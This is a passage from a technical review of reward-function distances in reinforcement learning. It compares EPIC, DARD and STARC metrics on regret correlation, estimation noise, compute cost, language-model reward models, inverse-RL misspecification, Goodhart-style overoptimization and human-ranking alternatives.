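A STARC distance depends on the transition dynamics because S'-redistribution does. Suppose we replace the fair coin with one that sends the agent to state 1 nine times out of ten. The expected reward of a toss is now 0.1 under R_A and 8.1 under R_D. An agent that optimizes R_D will toss on every move and get a return of 0.2 under R_A, when it could have got 2. With VAL and the uniform policy, the STARC distance between R_A and R_D rises from 0 to 0.81. Even a coin with odds of 51 to 49 gives a distance of 0.11, because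 R_D's rewards for a toss are so extreme.

If the coverage distribution stays uniform, the EPIC distance is 0.87 for all three coins. This is too high for the fair coin but a useful warning about the nine-to-one coin.

The starting state matters less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that if two rewards order the policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every distribution, as long as the agent can reach every state. A distance of zero therefore stays zero when the starting distribution changes. Positive distances can still change if the metric divides by max J − min J, which depends on the starting distribution.

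Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on the dynamics a meaningful limitation. The dynamics are often unknown, but one can estimate VAL by sampling next states, which any reinforcement learner can do, without knowing the transition probabilities. One picks a fixed policy, trains a neural network to estimate its value function under each reward, and averages over the sampled next states. The norm and the distance are also averages, which one can estimate from random transitions. If the agent will be deployed in a different environment from the one it trained in, one samples from the deployment environment instead.

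This works well for someone who has a simulator of the deployment environment. It doesn't help much when nobody knows in advance how that environment will differ from the training environment, which is the case EPIC was designed for. Building the environment into the distance also makes a proxy reward less useful in a benchmark. A proxy within 0.05 of the true reward in one environment may be further from it in another, so the benchmark's builders would have to measure the distance again using the true reward.

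Errors in the estimated values also change the distance. Suppose the network estimates R_A's values correctly but estimates R_B's value in state 2 as −0.6 instead of −1. The canonical form of R_B becomes (−0.5, 0.7, −0.9, 0.3), and the distance between the two equivalent rewards is 0.18 instead of 0. EPIC's shared batch of samples prevents such errors, but VAL's errors don't cancel if a separately trained network estimates the values for each reward.

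Skalse and colleagues add that V^π may come from a different environment, designed to make V^π easy to compute. This works for shaping because shaping lowers the values by Φ under any dynamics. It fails for S'-redistribution unless the user first replaces each reward with its expected value in the environment of interest. For example, R_A and R_D are equivalent in the world with the fair coin, but the distance between them there is 0.76 if we take their values from the world with the nine-to-one coin. After the replacement, both rewards give the same values and the distance is 0 again.

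Someone who expects the dynamics to change in a few known ways can compute a STARC distance under each version of the dynamics and take the largest. The maximum of several pseudometrics is also a pseudometric, so the triangle inequality still holds. The maximum is 0.81 for R_A and R_D with the three coins. It is 0 for Skalse and Abate's pair with the swapped rewards, no matter how many environments are included, although EPIC assigns that pair a positive distance.

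## Do the distances predict regret, and how far do they scale?

A useful distance should be small when optimizing one reward in place of the other loses little return. To see how closely the distances follow regret, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 small random environments and tested 222 distances in them. (They count 223 pseudometrics because regret itself is on their list.)

### Random environments

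Each environment had 32 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95. For each action in each state, the researchers drew a random number for every next state. They made the next states with numbers below 1 practically impossible and turned the other numbers into probabilities, which left about five possible next states per action.

They then drew random rewards for all 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 transitions. They gave some of the reward functions a random scale, a constant shift or potential shaping, and set most of the rewards in others to zero. Two reward functions drawn this way are almost always nearly at right angles, so most pairs would have been about equally far apart. To get closer pairs, they moved from one reward function to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the first function with the result of each step. Sixteen such series per environment gave 49,152 pairs.

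For each pair, they found an optimal policy for each reward function and measured that policy's regret under the other, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best returns. The table shows how strongly the average of the two regrets correlated with 16 of the distances. "Weighted" means each transition counts in proportion to its probability, so impossible transitions have no effect.

| Canonicalization | L2 | Weighted L2 | L1 | L2 without rescaling |
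|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.125 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.146 |

The first three columns use the same norm to rescale the rewards and measure the distance. The plain L2 column contains EPIC as Gleave's group defined it and DARD as Wulfe's group defined it, apart from the choice of transitions. VAL, the STARC canonicalization that uses the value function of a fixed policy, has the highest correlation in each of these columns and beats EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms that the researchers tried. DARD's lead of 0.004 over EPIC is too small to mean much. Rescaling was necessary for a higher correlation, since no distance without it exceeded 0.333.

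Part of VAL's lead comes from the choice of transitions. In the plain L2 column, EPIC and DARD give equal weight to all 4,096 transitions, about five sixths of which are impossible. Gleave et al. and Wulfe et al. mostly used transitions recorded from the environment in their own experiments, which is closer to the weighted column. In that column, VAL's lead over EPIC shrinks from 0.078 to 0.033. Weighting makes no difference to VAL because its canonical reward doesn't depend on the next state.

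The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that is not a STARC metric. It uses VALPotential, a version of VAL that removes shaping but skips the averaging over next states, so it doesn't remove S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by transition probability may have much the same effect as that averaging. VALPotential got 0.876 with L1 for rescaling and weighted L1 for the distance, but swapping the two norms gave −0.035.

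EPIC's canonicalization is almost as fragile. Its correlation falls to 0.052 with weighted L∞ for rescaling and plain L∞ for the distance. This is probably because the rescaling then ignores impossible transitions, while the distance is the largest difference on any transition, usually an impossible one. VAL's correlation is still 0.816 with these norms and stays above 0.70 with every pair of norms that includes rescaling. For someone who isn't sure which norm to use, this consistency is a better reason to choose VAL than its lead in the L2 column.

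### How far the correlations carry over

These environments are small enough to compute the distances exactly, so the correlations test the formulas without estimation error. But they cover only optimal policies, which reinforcement learning often fails to find in practice.

The correlations are weaker evidence of how well the distances work on learned rewards. Along each series of 16 steps, the distance and the regret both tend to grow, so any measure that can distinguish rewards near the true one from rewards far from it will correlate with regret to some extent. Benchmarking is harder because it requires ranking two learned rewards that are both fairly close to the true one, and a correlation over the whole range doesn't show whether a distance can do that.

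The steps also change the rewards for possible and impossible transitions in the same proportion, so the impossible transitions carry some information about the possible ones. This favors EPIC, because a neural network's errors on impossible transitions may be unrelated to its errors on possible ones. The environments also favor EPIC. Under the rule that generated them, the four actions together lead from each state to about half of all the states, so two randomly paired states are often only one move apart, which is almost never true in a maze or a robot's workspace.

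Other features of the test favour VAL. Each of the five or so outcomes of an action has its own independent random reward, so VAL removes a lot of irrelevant variation by averaging over outcomes. Averaging removes much less when actions have only one outcome or when rewards change smoothly from state to state.

VAL leads consistently in the experiments by Skalse and colleagues, but their environments all have the same size and come from the same generator. Their conclusion that STARC metrics perform noticeably better than earlier ones "for a wide range of environments" is therefore too strong. The evidence on learned rewards covers only a few models in a few simulated tasks. In one of them, a difference of 0.014 in DARD distance went with a 60% loss of return.

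### A shaped reward at distance 0.90

The same researchers also estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves its tip to a target. Eleven numbers describe a state and two describe an action, so they could not compute the distance exactly. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. They compared it with four other rewards, using VAL with a policy that acts at random. They took the L2 distance without halving it, so the results range from 0 to 2.

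| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate | Cosine implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped with a random potential | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| With a second, less important target | small | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, so its distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the overestimate to summing absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated distance for the negated reward is too low.

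The last column suggests a fuller explanation. If θ is the angle between two canonical rewards, their L2 distance after rescaling is √(2 − 2 cos θ). Independent noise in the two estimates moves the cosine towards zero, and therefore the distance towards √2 ≈ 1.41 from either side. Noise as large as the signal would halve the cosine, turning a true distance of 0 into 1 and a true distance of 2 into 1.73. These are not far from the 0.90 and 1.71 in the table.

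The noise probably comes from the value functions, because VAL adds one estimated value to each reward and subtracts another. With Reacher's discount factor of 0.99, a value is the sum of roughly 100 steps' worth of rewards, so a 1% error in it is as large as a typical reward. Errors at neighbouring states partly cancel, but errors from two separately trained networks don't.

The four estimates are still in the right order, because shrinking all the cosines by a similar factor preserves their order. If the factors differ too much, the order can change. Suppose two learned rewards have true cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with the true reward, and noise multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.7. The estimates are then 0.57 and 0.63, so the worse reward looks better. The factors differed by more than this in Reacher, where they were 0.60 for the shaped reward and 0.46 for the negated one.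 Four rewards this different are easy to rank, so ranking them correctly gives little reason to trust the estimated order of two good rewards.

When Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD in Reacher, both gave a shaped reward a distance of 0 because they use the same samples for both rewards. VAL could have the same advantage if we estimated values by averaging returns over the same simulated runs for both rewards. Shaping would then change each estimate by −Φ(s) plus a remainder that vanishes as the runs get longer, so the canonical rewards would agree. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Without one, we can still measure the noise by comparing the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. In Reacher that check gives 0.90, so an estimate of 0.90 for a learned reward would be compatible with a perfect match.

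### What the distances cost

Exact computation is practical only in small environments. EPIC's canonical form averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and VAL solves one linear equation per state to find its policy's values. Skalse and colleagues note that an exact STARC distance can be computed in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but this is still impractical when the states are continuous or are images.

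For sampled distances, the most detailed timings come from Gleave and colleagues, who made 25 comparisons between five rewards in PointMass on one workstation.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training three policies per reward | 4.1 hours | not given |

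(For NPEC, the main text of the paper gives 31 hours instead of 8.3. It is the slowest method either way, and the least precise.) EPIC's speed depends heavily on the precision required. At full precision it took almost half as long as training 15 policies, because using eight times as many samples per batch requires 64 times as many reward evaluations.

PointMass, where an agent moves along a line, is also one of the easiest training tasks. On a hard task, training takes far longer, while EPIC's running time grows only with the number of samples and the time needed to evaluate the reward, so EPIC is relatively faster for hard tasks with simple rewards. If the reward is a large neural network, evaluating it takes most of the time. At 100 evaluations per second, even the 17-second version would take almost two days, because each run needs 17 million evaluations.

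DARD also needs a transition model. Users without a simulator have to train this model, but they can then reuse it for every reward in that environment. VAL does not need a transition model if it can sample next states, but it needs a new value function for every reward, which is a real disadvantage for a benchmark with hundreds of learned rewards.

Nyanhongo and colleagues, who proposed SRRD for data that cover few transitions, consider VAL's use of value functions "somewhat contradictory". People compare rewards directly to avoid the computation needed to train a policy, and estimating a value function can take about as much. They therefore excluded value-based distances from those they set out to improve on. They also describe VAL's advantage in the random environments as marginal.

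VAL evaluates a policy without improving it. Skalse and colleagues require the policy to stay fixed, and it can simply act at random. A fixed policy removes the search for better behaviour, which is the part of reinforcement learning most likely to fail. It also avoids trying out behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage, which was one of the dangers of the rollout method. Acting at random isn't safe in a car or a hospital either, but the user can choose a cautious policy instead.

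The objection about computation is largely right for environments that need a neural network to represent the values. The Reacher result also suggests that VAL brings back the ambiguity of the rollout method, since a large distance might mean that the reward is wrong or only that the value function is badly fitted.

None of these results shows that a distance predicts regret in a very large environment. Nyanhongo and colleagues applied SRRD to the strategy game StarCraft II, but there they tested whether rewards from the same agent were closer together than rewards from different agents.

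### Same optimum, different training

A distance of zero means that two rewards agree on which policies are best, but it doesn't show whether an agent will find those policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on nine-by-nine grids. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its goal. The original reward is positive only at the goal. Two shaped versions use the remaining distance to the goal as the potential. One measures it in a straight line, and the other measures it along the shortest open path.

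Both potentials are zero at the goal and in the lava, as the guarantee requires for tasks that end, so an exact EPIC or STARC distance between any two of these rewards is zero. But the agent's average success rate over training was quite different for each reward. When the agent could see seven by seven cells, the rates were 0.56 with the original reward, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.84 with the shortest-path potential. With a view of five by five cells, they were 0.44, 0.45 and 0.79. Each figure averages ten runs. The shortest-path version's advantage over the original was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

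More informative shaping did not always help. In an easier task with the smaller view and a wall in place of the lava, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, while all ten runs with the original reward did. The agents that failed moved in loops. The researchers shifted the potential by a constant, which turned a small bonus for standing still into a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and they did not determine why.

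Shaping also changed what the agents did while they were learning. Over the first 500,000 steps, 53% of runs through the lava task ended in the lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% under the original reward (again with the larger view). The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it also has to be 0 in the lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore gets about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The shaping adds up to the same total over a whole run whether the agent dies or succeeds, so a fully trained agent gains nothing by dying, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned about the later rewards.

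To explain why equivalent rewards can train so differently, Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite Wiewiora (2003), who proved that shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those estimates are. They add that the shaped values may be harder for a neural network to represent when its input covers only part of the map. A distance that removes shaping can't detect either effect, because it discards the potential.

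Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*. Their potential is the agent's current estimate of the value function multiplied by a factor η, so the shaping changes as the agent learns. At any given moment the shaped reward is at distance zero from the original. Across 40 Atari games, the median score during training was higher with shaping than without, and η of about 2 worked best overall. For individual games, however, the researchers report the best of six values of η, so a user who has to pick η in advance should expect smaller gains. Their proof that learning converges covers only η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99 the upper limit is about 0.005, so the values that helped in Atari are far outside that range.

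Someone choosing a reward to train on can use its distance from the intended reward to check what the agent will aim for, but this doesn't replace a trial run.

### Reward models for language models

A reward model that scores a chatbot's answers is also a reward function. The formulas below give the distances for this case and are derived from their definitions, not from experiments.

In the simplest description, the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the run ends after one step. The potential must be zero at the end, so shaping adds only −Φ(x), a constant that depends on the prompt. Such a constant is harmless because the language model chooses the response and has no influence on the prompt. There is nothing to redistribute either, since each response leads to a single outcome. VAL then takes a simple form:

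c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)]

where Y is a response to the same prompt from some fixed language model. To compute the distance between two reward models, we sample several responses to each prompt, score them with both models, subtract each model's average score for that prompt, and take the Pearson distance between the remaining scores.

The subtraction can reverse the verdict. Suppose that two reward models score a better and a worse answer to each of two prompts:

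| | Easy prompt, better answer | Easy prompt, worse answer | Hard prompt, better answer | Hard prompt, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The raw scores have a correlation of 0.96 and a Pearson distance of 0.14, because both models give higher scores on the easy prompt. After we subtract each prompt's average score, Model 1 gives 0.5 to each better answer and −0.5 to each worse one, and Model 2 does the reverse. The distance is now 1, the maximum, which is correct because the models rank the answers in opposite order for every choice the chatbot has to make.

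Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these comparisons, so the training data don't determine that constant. A raw correlation across prompts may mostly reflect these arbitrary constants.

Each prompt has its own constant, but all prompts share one scale. If a reward model doubled the score differences on only one prompt, the best answer to each prompt would stay the same, but a policy that does well on that prompt and badly on another could rank higher. Averaging per-prompt correlations would therefore give a looser measure than a STARC distance.

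Even the shared scale can matter. Developers often train a language model with a penalty that keeps it close to its original version. Multiplying the reward by 100 without changing the penalty makes the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward, and the resulting model may be very different. R and 100R are then equivalent only if the developers also multiply the penalty by 100.

EPIC would also remove the prompt's constant here, but because it draws actions independently of states, it would compute a prompt's average score from responses to other prompts, such as a cake recipe given in answer to a question about tax. Reward models are trained on few such pairs, and their errors on them would affect the distance. VAL avoids this by using responses to the same prompt, and it takes little compute in this setting because the value function is only an average. A thousand prompts with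 16 responses each take 16,000 evaluations per reward model. Both models score the same responses, so the prompts' constants cancel exactly, without the noise that spoiled the estimates in Reacher.

### Token by token

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can also treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the old text with that token added. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two texts drawn uniformly at random have a 1 in 125 trillion chance of sharing their first three tokens. If EPIC draws states independently, practically every transition in its averages goes from one text to an unrelated one.

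A reward model that scores finished texts has no natural value for such a jump. We could have it score the text at the end of the jump and ignore where the jump began. The average reward for leaving a state would then be the same for every state, so EPIC would subtract the same constant from every reward and would not remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt. EPIC could then assign a large distance to two equivalent reward models.

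DARD has the same difficulty in its last term, which pairs a text one token longer than s with a text that extends s'. The second text can follow the first only if both have the same token right after s. If tokens are drawn uniformly, this happens one time in 50,000.

VAL still works, because it compares a text only with its possible continuations. If the score comes at the end and there is no discounting, the canonical reward for a token is the change it makes to the expected final score. Over a whole response these changes add up to r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)], the same quantity as before. But estimating them takes a lot of compute, because the fixed language model has to finish the text many times from each position. A 500-token response with 16 continuations per position requires 8,000 completions.

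In the token view without discounting, spreading a response's total score over its tokens in any way is equivalent, up to shaping, to giving it all at the end. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text, so the reward collected so far is a function of the state, and any function of the state can serve as a potential. The STARC distance between a reward model that scores every step and one that scores only the finished answer is therefore zero if their totals agree, even though the two may train a language model at very different speeds.

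Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, compares answers to the same prompt, so it already ignores any constant added to all of that prompt's scores. It also ignores the size of the score differences, which a distance would take into account. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* both use EPIC on rewards that a model computes from images or text, but those rewards are for agents that act in an environment, not for a language model that writes answers.

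## What have these distances been used for, and what is used when no true reward is known?

Researchers have used the distances mostly to prove theorems about learned rewards and, less often, inside a learning algorithm. Both uses need a second reward to compare with. Most real tasks have no such reward, and practitioners can instead use a person's ranking of behaviour, which gives weaker guarantees.

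### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, so it has to assume a behavioural model, a rule that turns each reward function into a policy. One such model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, which no real person matches exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance with minimal canonicalization to study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model is wrong. They assume finitely many actions and finitely many states, with every state reachable. They also assume that the algorithm sees the demonstrator's whole policy, so any error comes from the model rather than a shortage of data.

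Suppose the algorithm assumes model f, but the demonstrator follows g. Roughly, f is ε-robust to g if every reward that explains the observed policy under f is within ε of the true reward. (The definition also requires that f has an error of at most ε when it is correct, and that f can produce every policy g produces.)

The first theorem covers models in which two rewards produce the same policy only if their distance is zero. These include the Boltzmann model and the maximum causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator trades reward against the randomness of its actions. Such a model f is ε-robust to another model g exactly when, for every true reward, g produces the policy that f would produce for some reward within ε of it. Assuming the wrong noise level is therefore harmless, since a less noisy Boltzmann demonstrator acts like one with the same reward scaled up, and scaling a reward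 moves it a distance of zero. The theorem doesn't cover perfectly optimal demonstrators, because rewards with the same optimal policies can order the other policies differently and so have a nonzero distance between them.

A wrong discount factor is much worse. Suppose potential shaping doesn't change a model's predictions, as is true of all the standard models. If the demonstrator's discount factor differs from the model's, however small the difference, then the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in any environment where the choice of action in some state affects what happens next. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60° between the projected rewards, slightly less than the 66° between R_A and R_C.

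As on the nine-cell floor, the cause is that shaping designed for one discount factor doesn't cancel under another. Even with factors as close as 0.95 and 0.94, a potential of 1,000 in one state adds 10 to the value of a route through it, far more than original rewards of about 1.

The same result holds for models that are unaffected by S'-redistribution when the algorithm assumes the wrong transition dynamics, even if the dynamics are wrong for only one action in one state. In the paper's example, two reward functions agree on the expected reward of every action on a slippery grid, so observing an agent there cannot distinguish them. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

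These theorems would be vacuous if they used EPIC instead of STARC. Starting from any reward, S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. The two rewards are indistinguishable under the standard models, so even a correct model would fail under EPIC.

Another theorem shows that if the candidate rewards include all those of some fixed size, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the error in the observed policy. In the two-state world, a Boltzmann demonstrator with temperature parameter 1 moves to state 2 with probability 50.25% under 0.01R_A and 49.75% under −0.01R_A. These rewards are opposites, but an observer would need about 160,000 moves for 50.25% to be two standard errors above an even split.

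For the Boltzmann model, a small enough policy error guarantees a small reward error if the sizes of the canonical rewards lie between two positive limits. The guarantee holds because the policy determines the canonical reward, and does so continuously on a closed and bounded set. How small the policy error must be depends on the environment. The lower limit amounts to assuming that the demonstrator cares at least a certain amount about its choices. A lower limit on the original rewards wouldn't help, because adding the same large shaping term to two tiny rewards makes both large without changing the behaviour.

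Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what someone wants. The theorems justify this caution because they rule out a general guarantee. But they describe the worst case, which requires extreme rewards when the mismatch is slight. An algorithm that favours small or simple rewards may never return such extreme rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of the negative results. The theorems don't show how often the errors occur in practice.

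### When more optimization hurts

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use a STARC metric, the angle between two projected rewards, to explain when this happens to a proxy reward used to train an agent.

We can see this in the two-state world. Let R_A be the true reward and R_C the proxy, and suppose the agent starts from the random policy. It improves its return under R_C by steepest ascent, always moving its occupancy measure in the direction that raises this return fastest.

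| Point on the path | Return, R_C | Return, R_A |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Optimal for R_C | 1 | 1 |

At first the path runs straight in the direction of R_C. This direction is at an angle of 66° to R_A, so the true return rises too, as it does for any angle below 90°. Then the path reaches an edge of the polytope, where the agent always leaves state 1 and leaves state 2 two times out of three. From there the path can only follow the edge, which still raises the return under R_C but lowers it under R_A. In larger environments the path may turn many times. After each turn the proxy return rises more slowly, and later segments are more likely to point away from the true reward.

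Karwowski and colleagues derive a test for whether a step is safe. Suppose training would move the agent from policy A to policy B, with occupancy measures η_A and η_B. Let J₁ be the return under the proxy and ‖R₁‖ the size of the projected proxy. Some reward within an angle θ of the proxy prefers A to B exactly when

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

If the left side is at least as large as the right, the step can't lower the return under any reward within θ. For R_C, ‖R₁‖ is 0.548, so the threshold at an angle of 66° is 0.50. The proxy return rises by 0.548 per unit of distance on the first segment, which is above the threshold, and by 0.267 along the edge, which is below it. The agent should therefore stop when it reaches the edge, where the true return is highest on this path.

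If the rate of gain keeps falling during training, stopping just before the first unsafe step gives the best worst-case return of any policy on the path, where the worst case is over all rewards of a fixed size within θ of the proxy. The paper also gives an objective whose optimum is the policy with the best worst-case return overall. This objective is the proxy return minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy.

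In the example, stopping leaves the agent with 1.25 under R_A, while the best policy gets 2. If the true reward had been R_C, the agent would have given up an eighth of the possible range without any benefit.

To see how common the problem is, Karwowski and colleagues generated random true rewards and proxies at various angles from them, in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return fell by some amount, however small, before the end of training. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the method only where avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right because about four in five runs had no fall to prevent.

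### Low training error does not bound the angle

The stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle θ between the two rewards, and if the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping. The researchers had generated both rewards, so they could compute θ. Someone with a learned reward has to estimate it, and a small error on the training data does not guarantee a small angle.

That inference can fail badly. Suppose a learned reward R_E equals R_A except that it gives 3 instead of 0 for staying in state 1. If one in a thousand training transitions is of this kind, the mean absolute error is only 0.003. But an agent that optimizes R_E goes to state 1 and stays there, which is the worst possible policy under R_A. The angle between the two rewards is 127°, which corresponds to a distance of 0.89.

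A low enough mean error guarantees that every individual error is small. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p in the data, no single error can exceed the mean error divided by p. With p = 1/1,000, guaranteeing that every error is below 0.01 requires a mean error below 0.00001. The required accuracy depends on the rarest transition, and a good demonstrator very rarely makes the worst mistakes, so a guarantee based on its data requires a very low mean error.

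### Choosing a skill by its reward

*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* applies EPIC in practice. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel start with a robot that has practised many skills without being given a task. Each skill is labelled by a vector z. During practice, a neural network learns to score how well a transition fits each z, and the robot learns to get high scores. The network is usually thrown away afterwards, but for any fixed z its score is a reward function, and the robot already has a policy for it.

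When a new task arrives, the method proceeds as follows.

1. Sample states uniformly from the robot's workspace.
2. Compute the EPIC distance between the task reward and the network's reward for a code z.
3. Change z to reduce the distance, and repeat.
4. Run the policy for the best z, then train it further on the task.

The researchers compared the first three steps, which need no trials in the environment, with methods that run trials to find a good skill. The table gives the return of the chosen skill before any further training, averaged over three seeds. "Search" means the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples codes near the best ones found so far.

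| Task | EPIC, search | Trials, search | Trials, 10 random skills | Random skill, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 95.9 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 16.7 |
| Push a block | 80.2 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Move a kettle | 105 | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Slide a cabinet open | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.81 | 2.00 |
| Open a hinged cabinet | 175 | 175 | 175 | 7.02 |
| Flip a light switch | 182 | 208 | 190 | 53.7 |

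EPIC did about as well as the trials, even though it never tried a skill. On longer tasks that need several skills in a row, the evidence is mixed. The best of three EPIC variants beat trials on four of six tasks, but the best variant differed between tasks. To choose each skill after the first, the method also had to run the robot to collect samples.

Minimizing EPIC worked much better than minimizing simpler distances. In one comparison, the skills chosen with EPIC earned 21.0, compared with 8.7 for L1 distance and 7.9 for L2. When the search also fitted the scale of the reward, the L1 and L2 results fell to 5.5 and 4.0, so a mismatch in scale can't be the only reason EPIC did better.

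When the researchers drew the transitions for the correlation from a small part of the state space instead of the whole workspace, the return fell from about 21 to 6 or less. Sparse rewards also caused problems. On a square plane of side 1, the EPIC distance hardly distinguished good skills from bad when the reward was given only within 0.03 of the goal, but it worked much better with a radius of 0.07. Of a thousand uniform samples, about 3 fall inside the smaller circle and 15 inside the larger, so with the smaller radius the correlation depends on very few points.

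This is a favourable setting for EPIC. Every candidate reward comes with a trained policy, so it doesn't matter that some rewards can be harder to learn from than others they are equivalent to. The method also needs a task reward that it can evaluate on any transition it samples.

### Replacing the true reward with a person's ranking

Evaluating a reward with these distances requires the true reward or a trusted proxy for comparison, and most real projects have neither. For example, an expert may recognize good driving but be unable to write down a reward for it.

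Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this case. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of probability distributions over trajectories, and says which is better or that they are equal. The reward function and its discount factor rank the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

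σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the paper's example, a reward for a self-driving car gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten and otherwise completes the trip safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A sensible person would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs that can be formed from the safe trip, staying parked, the crash and the risky policy. Subtracting the one disagreement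 from the five agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Without the risky policy, only the three plain outcomes would be ranked, and the reward would score a perfect 1, as would any reward with a negative return for a crash. Comparing gambles tests how large the penalty is. Here, the penalty for a crash must exceed 90 for the reward to rank the policies as the person does.

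The formula can also compare two reward functions. For the four policies in the earlier table of occupancy measures, the coefficient is 1 for R_A and R_B, and 0.4 for R_A and R_C.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for trajectories that never end, the coefficient is unaffected by potential shaping if and only if the two members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise some potential can reverse the ranking, for the same reason that varying starts distort ERC. Different pairs may still start in different places, so this condition is easier to meet than ERC's, which requires the same start for all trajectories.

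Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient, and in the infinite-horizon setting neither does adding a constant. S'-redistribution can change it when the person ranks single trajectories, because redistribution changes how much a trajectory's return depends on which transitions happen by chance.

### Does it help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent moves around a small grid with food and water and should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task.

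| Information shown | Success rate | Workload (1 to 7) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 | 661 s |
| With the coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 | 334 s |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 | 393 s |

The gains in success and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also exclude the work of producing the ranking. The 41% improvement in success reported in the abstract is a relative gain.

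The test was easier than a real project in two ways. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the same measure of hunger that they later used to decide which choices were successes, instead of asking a human expert. The two rewards in each pair also differed greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were free of hunger for fewer than 2 of 200 steps, compared with 30 to 52 steps for agents trained on the better one. The study shows that practitioners can use the number, and that it separates good rewards from terrible ones. It gives little evidence about how well the number works when human rankings are inconsistent or when both rewards are fairly good.

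Twelve trajectories may also be too few for fine distinctions. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, compared with 0.93 for coefficients from 25 trajectories.

### What the ranking gives up

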